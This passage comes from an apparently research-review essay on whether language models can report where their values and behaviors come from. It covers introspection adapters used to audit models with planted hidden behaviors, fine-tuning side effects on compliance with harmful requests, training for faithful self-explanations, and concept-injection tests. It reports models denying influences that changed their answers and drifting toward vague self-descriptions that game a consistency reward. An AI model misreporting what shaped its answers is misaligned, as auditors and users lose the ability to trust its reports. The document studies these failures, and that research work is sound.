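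Even so, this is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know where a chatbot's values come from. Those values come mostly from pretraining and the developer's post-training, so they are already in the model before anyone makes altered copies of it. When the researchers attached an adapter to the original model, many of the model's reports described behaviors it didn't have, which came from the adapter's training examples.

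The adapter's training data also affected its correct reports. In one comparison, adding copies with harmless roles, such as a medical expert, to that data reduced reports of misaligned traits in AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, even though the models' behavior had not changed. An auditor therefore has to investigate the origins of both the value and the self-report.

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapters bring out information already in the model rather than teach it a new ability. In Qwen3 14B, adding a single fixed pattern to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They don't claim that the adapters produce introspection in the strict sense, which would require the model to have access to facts about itself that the training data doesn't supply.

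### Side effects that nobody intended

Developers often fine-tune a model for one purpose and change something else by accident. A company might train a chatbot on customer-support conversations and find that it has become more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models could report such side effects. In most earlier work, researchers had chosen which behavior to train into the model. Yoshida's team collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, from the website Hugging Face.

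They gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence, fraud and privacy violations, to each fine-tuned version and its original. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The researchers compared the two versions' average scores in each category to see whether fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier there. They then trained an ordinary introspection adapter to report these changes, and another that processes the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning separately.

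The table shows how often the reports correctly said "safer," "unchanged" or "riskier" for fine-tuned versions that the adapters had not seen in training.

| | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the commonest label | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
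| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Adapter with separate inputs | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. A developer who asked a fine-tuned model whether it had become less safe would learn nothing useful. Much of the adapters' large improvement comes from learning which answer is most common. On new categories, the better adapter beat always giving the most common answer by about 8 points for Qwen and only 1 for Gemma.

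The better adapter was also more accurate than the probe on these unseen versions, though the probe did better overall on familiar versions with new categories. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that classification accuracy alone doesn't give adapters a clear practical advantage. An adapter can also describe the change in words. Models with adapters wrote better reports than models without them in every comparison, but other models wrote the reference reports and graded the answers.

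In this study, too, the models reported how fine-tuning had changed them but not which part of the training had caused the change. A model could correctly report that it had become riskier on fraud without being able to identify whether the cause was the customer-support conversations, their tone or a handful of bad examples.

### Reports made from the training data

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, made a new adapter for each model they examined. They subtracted the model's activations on ordinary prompts from its activations on prompts from its fine-tuning data, which gave them a pattern that should represent what the model had learned. They then trained the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model answered general questions about itself. A further constraint kept the model from displaying the behavior instead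 of describing it, for instance answering in French when the behavior was switching to French.

The model gave at least one correct report in five tries on 66% of questions across seven hidden behaviors and a control with none. The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues scored 39%, ranging from a perfect score on a model that inserted French phrases into English answers to zero on one that switched entirely to French.

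Both methods often led models to invent behaviors, in 59% of all responses with the introspection adapter and 29% with the new method. Independent raters who checked a sample found a 1.3- to 1.7-fold reduction, rather than the roughly twofold one these figures imply. For an auditor, an invented behavior is worse than no report because it suggests something definite to investigate. On the two behaviors that the introspection adapter almost never detected, at least 99% of its responses described a wrong behavior.

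Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested whether the reports merely repeated the training data. They saved copies of the French-switching model at five points in its fine-tuning and made an adapter for each copy from the same data. The model reported the behavior on at most 8% of questions at the first two points, before it had properly learned it, and on above 50% at the later points, when it had. If the data alone had determined the reports, they should have been about as frequent at every point.

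This is good evidence that the reports reflect something the training left in the model. However, the researchers already knew the training source because they had chosen which data to use for the pattern. Developers can use the method to learn what a known dataset taught the model, but someone who knows only that a model excuses narrators can't yet use it to find the dataset responsible.

### What does it prove if a model endorses its values?

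Developers may also ask whether a model agrees with the values they have trained into it. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will come to endorse its constitution after careful reflection, because they think values that one has examined and endorsed are more robust than imposed values, which are likely to be brittle. They already ask Claude models for feedback on the constitution and want to know if Claude comes to disagree with it.

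Anthropic doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on whether Claude accepts the company's reasoning, and it writes that Claude may be uncertain whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. This caution seems right, because training on documents that present a value favorably would probably lead a model to endorse that value, whether good or bad. The model's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the developers chose well. Disagreement would be more informative because it goes against what the training encouraged.

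*Section 7*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test that showed four Claude models the full constitution 25 times each. Mythos Preview endorsed it in the first sentence of every response. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after working through tensions. The endorsement rate was 48% for Sonnet 4.6 and 16% for Haiku 4.5.

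Haiku 4.5 endorsed the constitution least often. It is also the only one of the four models that predates Anthropic's decision to use the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on all its new models. We would expect this pattern if the training produced the endorsement, but the models also differ in size and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that it did.

All 25 responses from Mythos Preview pointed out that asking a model to evaluate a document it was trained on is circular, compared with 13 of 25 from Opus 4.6. These responses are sensible and correctly identify the constitution as a training source. But a model given the constitution could make the same point without detecting anything about its own past, because Askell and colleagues state in the preface that the document plays a crucial role in Claude's training.

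Endorsing a value is different from explaining its origin. If a model says it values honesty because people need to be able to rely on its answers, it has given a good reason for honesty, but the reason would be equally good whether the model acquired the value from documents, ratings or novels.

### The same value from different training

No one seems to have published a study that gives models the same moral value through different kinds of training and then asks each model which kind it received. This would be the most direct test of whether a model can tell which training gave it a value, and researchers already have some of the models they would need.

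Kutasov and colleagues turned documents about Claude's values into chats with the same content, in which a user asks about the values and the assistant answers. They trained separate models on the documents and on the chats. AuditBench similarly has four models for each of its 14 behaviors, two trained on sample conversations and two on invented documents. A researcher could ask these models which kind of material they had learned from.

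However, a correct answer might not depend on memory of the training. In the experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, the models trained on documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up fewer. Anyone who knew this could question a model about the constitution and guess how it had been trained. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training on chats may accidentally teach a model that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about its values. If so, using chats to train a model to talk about its origins could make its answers less reliable.

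Another comparison has the same difficulty. Training on 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of temptation scenarios reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of bad behavior to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas had a similar effect. But the model trained on advice did better on a broader audit, so an outsider could still tell the two models apart.

A purpose-built test would have to remove such clues. Researchers could train some copies of a model, chosen at random, to dislike secrecy and the others to like it. Within each group, they could train some copies on example verdicts, some on documents about an AI that judges this way, and some by reinforcement learning that rewards such verdicts. They would then adjust the amount of training until all the copies with the same value judged a large set of new cases alike.

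Researchers should also vary what the models read about their training. Some copies would get documents that correctly state how they acquired their view of secrecy, some would get false ones, and some would get none. The documents shouldn't say whether that view favors secrecy, or they would teach the value as well. The table shows the answers to expect if the models rely on what they read, and if they rely on a trace left by training.

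| Actual training | Training described in the documents | Answer from reading | Answer from a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example verdicts | Example verdicts | Example verdicts | Example verdicts |
| Example verdicts | Rewards | Rewards | Example verdicts |
| Rewards | Example verdicts | Example verdicts | Rewards |
| Rewards | None | A guess | Rewards |

The first row, which describes a model whose developer has published an honest account of its training, can't distinguish the two explanations. The next two rows matter most. If models repeated what the false documents said, their correct answers elsewhere would be no evidence of self-knowledge. They would be drawing on something left by the training itself if they named the actual training despite the documents.

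The copies with no documents are needed to measure guessing. Most chatbots have had some training on human feedback, so a real chatbot that always credits human feedback will often be right. Such generic answers seem likely, since Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' self-reports predicted a model's behavior better than its own did. With three equally common kinds of training, always giving the same answer would be right only a third of the time.

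If the models failed, the researchers could train an adapter to name the kind of training that produced a value, using copies whose training they know, and test it on values it had not seen. They should also give a probe the same activations. If the probe did equally well, the training would have left a readable trace, but there would be little reason to say that the model itself had recognized that trace.

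But values in commercial models may have more than one source. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents, high-quality example conversations and reinforcement learning each improved Claude's behavior, and that the improvements added up. Researchers could therefore train some copies of a model on two kinds of material in known proportions and ask those copies which kind contributed more to a value. The larger dataset might not have had the larger effect, so researchers would have to find the correct answer by training more copies, leaving out each kind in turn.

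## Can training make models' self-explanations more accurate?

To train a model to explain itself accurately, developers need to know which explanations are correct. Human raters can judge only whether an explanation sounds right, so training on their ratings would probably make its explanations more persuasive rather than more faithful.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the raters' opinions. Some use preferences they put into the model, or rerun the prompt with a piece removed. Others use records of an earlier version's behavior, or reward the model when its words match its behavior. A model might also score well on any of these by guessing, so controls for guessing matter as much as the gains in score.

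### Preferences the researchers already knew

Plunkett and colleagues had trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preference weights, so they knew roughly what a correct report would be. In a second round of fine-tuning, they showed the models correct reports for 50 of the characters, such as a list of the five weights Macbeth uses when choosing condos. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then repeated the process with the two halves swapped and averaged the results.

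After training, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights behind the models' choices rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The models can't have memorized these reports, because the training data included no reports about the characters in the test. The data also couldn't have taught the models what characters typically want, since the weights were random.

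The researchers also guarded against a subtler kind of guessing. The models' learned weights probably still included some common sense, such as a preference for larger condos. If the correct reports had listed those weights, the models could have improved by adding a little common sense to every report. The researchers therefore used the intended weights, even though these described the models slightly less well.

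They then tested preferences that nobody had instilled in the models, using 100 new characters facing new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. They inferred the models' preference weights from 100 choices per character. After the models were trained on reports for all the original characters, the correlation between reported and inferred weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

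This result is more relevant to chatbots, whose values mostly come from their ordinary training. But it is easier to explain without self-knowledge, since common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. The training may have only taught the models to express a preference as a number, for example by using large negative weights for things that count against an option. Asking another model with the same training to guess GPT-4o's weights would have helped test this.

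### Running the prompt again without the suggestion

Zhou and colleagues turned their removal test into a training method called CREDIT. They first run the test, with four reruns per question, to find whether each suggestion was influential. They then rewrite only the last line of the model's response, where the model names the information it relied on. If the suggestion was influential, they name it there and add, "I would not have given this answer without it." Otherwise they write "none". Finally, they fine-tune the model on its own response with the corrected line.

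Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86 after training, and two repeat runs reached 0.87 and 0.90. Before training, the model never acknowledged the suggestions that had influenced it. Afterwards it missed 14% of them, and it wrongly reported being influenced by 14% of the other suggestions. On a larger set that included questions about misconceptions, which the training had not covered, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the best frontier model.

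To check whether the model had learned only to write such lines more often, the researchers trained another copy with the corrected lines shuffled among the examples. That copy scored 0.50. Balanced accuracy also rose from 0.49 to 0.77 among answers that matched the suggestion, which suggests the model had not just learned to credit a suggestion whenever its answer matched, since that rule is useless in those cases.

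The trained model may still decide whether to credit information partly by how sure it is of an answer. When it agreed with information it hadn't needed, it wrongly credited that information 16% of the time if all four reruns had given the same answer, and 40% if only three had. A model that credited suggestions whenever it was unsure would make similar mistakes. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because CREDIT also did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer.

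CREDIT doesn't make a model less suggestible. Wrong suggestions made 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers wrong before training and 18% afterwards. In one case, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy had played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*. Without the suggestion, the model named Bobby Ewing all four times. With it, the trained model answered J.R. Ewing and wrote that it hadn't relied on anything.

### Training one kind of report at a time

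Zhou and colleagues also tried training the chain of thought instead of the final line. Wherever the user's suggestion was shaping the answer, they added a sentence to the reasoning that said so. Balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, so a user who sees only the answer would gain nothing from this training. Leaving the final line out of the training made no difference, so the model hadn't just learned to end with "none".

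The kinds of information covered in training also matter. The table gives Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy after training on user suggestions alone and after full CREDIT training, which added retrieved passages, tool outputs and other AIs' answers.

| Source of the suggested answer | Untrained | User suggestions only | Full CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
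| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User claiming expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt (not in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the reports about tool outputs much worse. The model had learned to credit either the user or nothing, and in a separate check it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool output had changed its answer. A developer who tested only user suggestions would think the training had worked. Full training carried over to some new sources but barely to notes in the system prompt, which users of an app usually can't see.

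Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap between detecting an influence and mentioning it. They inserted single words or users' opinions into questions. For example, one question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" might change the motive a model gives from being helpful to taking credit. They measured how well models' reports correlated with whether the insertion had changed the answer.

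Researchers first fine-tuned models to say yes or no when asked if an inserted word had changed their decision. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between its answers and whether the word had changed its decision rose from about zero to .54. But when the same models had to explain their answers, they failed to mention influences they could detect, and often wrote that the word had made no difference.

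The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves, rewarding those that mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. This raised the correlation between influence and mention to .54 for Llama and .40 for Qwen3-8B on random words, and to .66 and .61 on users' opinions. The paper gives the same two correlations on users' opinions for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying error.

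Half of the training cases were influential, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only half the possible reward. This balance seems to have been important. When Zhou and colleagues tried the same reward on data where about 79% of responses were non-influential, their model stayed near chance because it could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". They had also left out other parts of the method, so they draw no conclusion about the method itself.

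The gains carried over to new sets of questions, but barely from one kind of insertion to another. Llama scored .18 on users' opinions after training on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with random words.

### Influences that change only some verdicts

Moral verdicts would be harder to label in this way. In the invented figures for the diary case, the model with agreeable ratings in its training excuses the woman in 80% of first-person runs and 50% of third-person runs. Suppose it excuses her when she tells the story, and researchers rerun the case four times in the third person. CREDIT's rule counts the narrator as influential if at most one rerun excuses her, and as non-influential if at least three do. Since each rerun has a 50% chance of excusing her, the researchers would have a 5 in 16 chance of applying each label and a 6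 in 16 chance of dropping the case.

The model would then learn from labels that are close to random. The problem is less severe for trivia, where Zhou and colleagues estimated that 97% to 98% of labels would stay the same if they repeated the reruns. More reruns wouldn't fully solve it for the diary case, because her telling the story makes a lenient verdict more likely without being necessary for one. A better training answer would give the share of lenient first-person verdicts that depend on her telling the story. If her telling it never makes a verdict harsher, that share is three in eight (80% minus 50%, divided by 80%).

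### Labels from an earlier version of the model

Training can also change a model's decisions, which can make the labels used in training out of date. Before training, Cheah and colleagues identified which insertions influenced the models' decisions, and they never updated those labels. They acknowledge that their scores may have risen partly because the models' decisions changed to match the original labels, not only because the explanations improved.

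Guo and colleagues found that old labels can still teach a model to describe its new behavior. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt, and took the correct replies from the original model's behavior. Their training minimizes

loss(*M*) = average of −log P(correct explanation | question) + λ × average of KL(*M*₀ ‖ *M*)

The first term is small when the current model *M* gives explanations that were correct for the original model *M*₀. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far *M*'s answers to ordinary prompts have moved from *M*₀'s. The weight on the second term, λ, was 1 in the main experiments.

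The second term reduced the drift but didn't stop it, so on some new prompts the explanation that was right for the original model was wrong for the trained one. On these prompts, the trained model usually described its current behavior, even though all its training examples described the original model.

| Task | Disagreements settled in favor of current behavior |
|---|---|
| Exam questions with a hint | 79% |
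| Verdicts on Reddit disputes | 82% |
| Refusals, given a stated user role | 63% |

Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The coupling disappeared when they dropped the second term. The model's behavior then drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

The Reddit figure is encouraging because it concerns moral verdicts, based on nearly 25,000 stories that the researchers split into training and test sets. However, the cue was the instruction to judge the person in the post, not the choice of narrator. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to report how its verdicts depend on that instruction, but not that it could tell the woman with the diary how much being the narrator had helped her.

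The labels can come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with ones from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behavior better than they fitted either set of labels, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another experiment, the researchers falsified some labels. The coupling persisted when at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behavior, but not when 60% or fewer did.

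For developers, it may matter most whether explanations stay accurate when other training changes a model's behavior. Guo and colleagues taught a model arbitrary answers to nonsense science questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions, though its training included no examples of such explanations. A version without the nonsense training could predict those answers only at chance. In a more realistic test, they mixed in warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make models more agreeable, and the model's explanations changed along with its behavior. If a developer trained a model on agreeable ratings in this way, it might learn to report its new leniency, but it wouldn't learn to report that the ratings had caused it.

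### Evidence from inside the network

Guo and colleagues also looked for signs that the explanations use the same internal information as the answers. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied activations from the model's run on one question into its run on the other, one layer and word position at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation.

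The more a copy shifted the answer, the more it tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of .89 across positions. The correlation was .53 in the model trained without the second term and .20 in the untrained model. This is evidence that the full training made explanations depend more on whatever produces the answers, since memorized explanations wouldn't need to respond to the same changes.

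The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, which its explanation has to predict. For this answer, the researchers found a correlation when they copied activations in one direction but not the other, and they can't explain why. They also don't fully know when coupling occurs. It failed in models with small adapters, even though these drifted less, and became stronger at high learning rates, which made the model drift more. Each model learned only one task.

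### Rewarding a match between words and behavior

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its description of itself matches what it does. The model describes how it handles a kind of request in one conversation and responds to a request of that kind in another. The training can change either the description or the behavior to make the two match.

They first tried this with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and probability of heads. The model learned to write out flips for all of them, and for half of them it also learned the probability. For 40 of the others, it had to state the probability itself and earned a reward that depended on its own flips. If it had written *h* heads in *n* flips and stated a probability *p*, the reward was in effect

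score = *h* log *p* + (*n* − *h*) log(1 − *p*)

If a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips, stating a 0.5 probability of heads scores −6.9, while stating 0.7 scores −6.1, the best possible. An accurate description therefore gets the highest score even if nobody tells the model the right answer.

The researchers kept the last ten coins out of this stage. On those coins, the fit between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from an *R*² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62. So the model learned about as much from its own flips as from the true probabilities, though ten coins is a small sample.

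The next experiment used rules in ordinary language. Llama 3.1 8B said that it would refuse requests involving discrimination, then complied when asked to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. No formula can check whether a response fits such a rule, so a panel of AI judges decided, each following a different ethical theory. The researchers then trained Llama to describe its rules more accurately, and Google's Gemini used the new descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse according to them. Llama refused 92% of these, up from 36% before training, and complied with 99% of the requests that its description said it would accept.

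Training the behavior instead made the model safer. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. But the model's descriptions made Gemini less accurate at predicting when the model would refuse. The normalized gain was −0.29, compared with 0.81 after training the descriptions.

These two directions are very different for the question of origins. If a model claims to judge everyone by the same standard, behavior training could make the claim true by making the model less lenient toward narrators. That would benefit the woman's flatmate, but it wouldn't explain why the model had excused the woman before.

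Rewarding agreement can also encourage vague descriptions. Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted toward saying they follow the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response. "I try to be fair to everyone involved" would too. To counter this, they asked for specific conditions and used judges with conflicting moral views, who should disagree about vague rules. They still had trouble with Qwen3-8B, which seldom refuses anything, so a vague rule about refusals scored as well as a precise one.

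### From everyday requests to moral verdicts

Improvements on planted cues often don't carry over to ordinary prompts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Hase and Potts's training method gained 35 points with planted cues but only 2 on more general questions. Their own training used the experiments in which an AI agent had edited real users' prompts to find what caused surprising behavior. A model saw its earlier response and a proposed edit, and had to say whether the edit would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions.

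The researchers also tested it on Reddit disputes, which they had not targeted in training. The user gave an opinion, for example that they were pretty sure the poster was not at fault, and the model gave a verdict that agreed. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. The table shows how often each model answered yes. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the same transcripts and answered the question about the Qwen models.

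| Who answered, about which model | Opinion had changed the verdict | Opinion had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B about itself, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B about itself, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Claude about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B about itself, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B about itself, trained | 11% | 0% |
| Claude about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

The result for Qwen3-8B is the best evidence so far that training can improve a model's reports on what influenced its moral verdicts, and it is especially impressive because the training examples came from everyday requests. The much larger Qwen model still almost always answered no, although its probabilities separated the two groups better than its answers did. Qwen3-8B improved less on exam questions with cues. It said yes in 83% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, but also in 53% of those where it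 hadn't.

Karvonen and colleagues made the test cleaner by excluding intermediate effects. They counted a factor as an influence only if it changed the rate of an answer by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no influence only if it changed the rate by at most 15. In the diary figures, who tells the story changes the rate of blame by 30 points and her stated worry changes it by 40, so the test would exclude both.

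A user is also more likely to ask "why?" than to propose an edit. The researchers trained separate versions of the models to write full explanations, with mixed results. On the Reddit disputes, Qwen3-8B trained this way credited the user's opinion for 84% of the verdicts that the opinion had changed, and for 82% of those it hadn't. It had learned to mention opinions, but not to tell which verdicts they had changed. The larger Qwen did better, crediting the opinion for 61% of the verdicts it had changed and 31% of those it hadn't. On everyday requests, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the effects they confidently described were often wrong.

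### Could another model have learned the same thing?

Qwen3-8B may have improved on the Reddit test by learning something general about itself, such as that it usually gives in to users when a dispute is close. That would make its reports more useful, but another model could learn the same pattern. Researchers can test this by training a second model on the same examples and comparing the two.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behavior and, in separate runs, on each other's, using about 24,000 examples per run. On new everyday requests, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did. All of the trained models came close to or matched Claude, which had no such training. The training therefore seems to have taught them what any capable observer could learn.

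Guo and colleagues got a different result on exam questions with hints. They trained a copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the behavior and correct explanations of the model they had already trained. The copy explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. So the trained model's accuracy was not just a result of it becoming easier to predict.

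The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when the prompts are more varied. Neither group reports this comparison for moral verdicts.

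## When a self-report is accurate, does it come from access to the model's own workings?

Suppose a model says that it is more lenient toward people who tell their own stories, and tests confirm this. The model could have inferred it from chatbots' reputation for flattering users. It might have reread its verdicts earlier in the conversation and noticed a pattern. Fine-tuning might have taught it to make this statement along with the behavior. Or part of the network might have detected, while the model was judging, that the narrator's role was affecting the verdict. The model would use the same words in every case, but different things could make them false.

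| Source of the report | What would make it inaccurate |
|---|---|
| Common sense | An unusual value, such as a liking for secrecy |
| The model's own earlier text | Text that someone else wrote or edited |
| A self-description learned in training | Later training that changes the behavior but not the description |
| Access to internal states | A fault in whatever detects those states |

Researchers can rule out common sense as the source of an accurate report by instilling random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and rule out rereading by asking for the report in a new conversation. A learned self-description is harder to rule out because it is stored in the same weights as the behavior. To test for it, researchers can change what happens inside the model while keeping its weights and the prompt the same, then check whether the report changes too.

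They can also test for privileged access directly, by checking whether the model does better than an outsider who has the same evidence.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model can. One question asked whether a company should charge customers for software updates, and offered one answer in favor and one against. Instead of answering, the model had to predict whether it would pick the wealth-seeking option. The researchers fine-tuned the model on correct predictions about itself, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On sets of questions new to both, each model they studied predicted its own answers better than the second model did.

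The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior through further training that included no new examples of predictions. On prompts where its answer changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%, averaged over several properties of the answer. For predictions of the answer's ethical stance, the figures were 76% and 24%. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers. But the further training may have shifted the choices and the predictions in the same direction, as it seems to have done with attitudes to risk.

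*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' own summary, reports that models had trouble predicting longer outputs, such as stories, and that training them to predict their own behavior did not make them better at related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Later researchers have mostly questioned what the result means. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that it shows privileged access, but point out that the model could be simulating itself. It might process the question as if it were about to answer, then report the answer it would give. Similarly, someone can predict whether she would accept a dinner invitation by imagining that she has received one, without observing how she makes decisions.

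Simulation would still be useful for questions about origins. If the woman who read her flatmate's diary asks whether a third-person account would have received the same verdict, a model that could simulate its answer to both versions would answer correctly, even if it hadn't noticed what influenced its original verdict.

According to Singh and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test, in which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. Some apparent successes fail this test. More recent evidence on self-explanations is also mixed. Guo and colleagues found that a model had an advantage over a trained copy on exam questions with hints, while Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage on everyday requests.

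### Adding a concept and asking about it

Concept injection tests access by changing the model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey used it on Claude models, including in the experiment where a model accepted the planted word "bread" as its own. The main test starts with a pattern of activations that represents a known concept. Lindsey added it at one layer of the network while the model read and answered a question:

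altered activations = normal activations + strength × concept pattern

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" and would do so in only some trials. They then asked whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Because the prompt was the same with and without the injection, the model couldn't get the answer from it.

To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something and name the concept correctly. It also had to report the injection before writing the injected word, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own odd output. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one.

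The models usually didn't detect a weakly injected concept, while a strongly injected one took over the answer. A model injected with "dust", for example, described a speck of dust as if it were there. In one failure, a model injected with "ocean" said it detected nothing but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the concept was clearly affecting its words even though the model didn't report it.

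Lindsey also checked whether the injections made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes in general. They did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model detected random patterns less often than meaningful ones, noticing them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a higher strength. It was best at detecting abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal", which is mildly encouraging for moral self-reports.

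In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into a model while it read an unrelated sentence. All the models tested could both report the concept and copy out the sentence well above chance, so they weren't just mistaking the injected concept for text in the prompt.

Lindsey cautions that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The experiments verify only that a model detected an injection and named its content. When Opus described an injected thought as "overly intense", it may have made that up. Injection also puts a model in a state it would never normally reach, so it is unclear how well the results apply to ordinary use.

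Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the model's internal processing, not through text it has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just putting the state into words. If researchers stimulate the concept of love and the model says "I am thinking about love", it may have started a stock sentence and finished it with the word it was being pushed toward. Asking whether it notices an unexpected thought makes this explanation less likely, but Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate the last condition directly.

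### Noticing a thought or noticing that something is odd

Singh and colleagues argue that the last condition is the crucial one. They hold that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and "second-order computation", in which the model represents something about its own representations. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. It would detect many injections, but we wouldn't say it was examining its own thoughts.

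They first looked at experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one of these, Ji-An and colleagues used short moral statements, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". They computed a score from Llama 3.1 8B's activations on each statement and divided the statements into two groups by score. They then showed the model some statements with their groups and asked it to assign new ones. The model did well, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

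However, the score came from a formula trained to separate wrong acts from acceptable ones, so the model could have sorted the statements by judging the acts, as any reader could. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the formula, so that the groups no longer followed the meaning of the statements, accuracy dropped almost to what the model could get by always choosing the larger group. In another version, they grouped the statements by the main pattern of variation in the activations, without moral labels. A simple classifier that saw only the words did at least as well as the model.

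They found a similar result in an experiment on conflicts between a model's learned knowledge and the information in its prompt. Llama 3 70B sorted the strength of its own belief into three levels with 46% accuracy, while a classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%.

The shuffled labels may be a somewhat unfair test, because a model might have access only to internal states that mean something. Even so, Singh and colleagues are right that the original results don't show privileged access. The same problem would arise if someone asked a model whether it felt disapproval of the woman who read the diary. It could judge what she did and give the right answer without examining its own state.

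Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because the answer can't be inferred from the prompt, but Singh and colleagues object that a model may detect only that something is unusual. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unmodified by any injection. A model that detects injections specifically should be able to tell these trials from real injections.

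Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but when their only options were an injection or nothing, they also labeled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they still failed to tell injections from obsession prompts. Llama was near chance and leaned toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

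This is strong evidence that a model can pass the original test without monitoring its internal states. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which Singh and colleagues couldn't test because outsiders can't access its activations. They also acknowledge that models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of trial apart, but that this wouldn't prove introspection, because a model might just recognize the typical signs of an injection.

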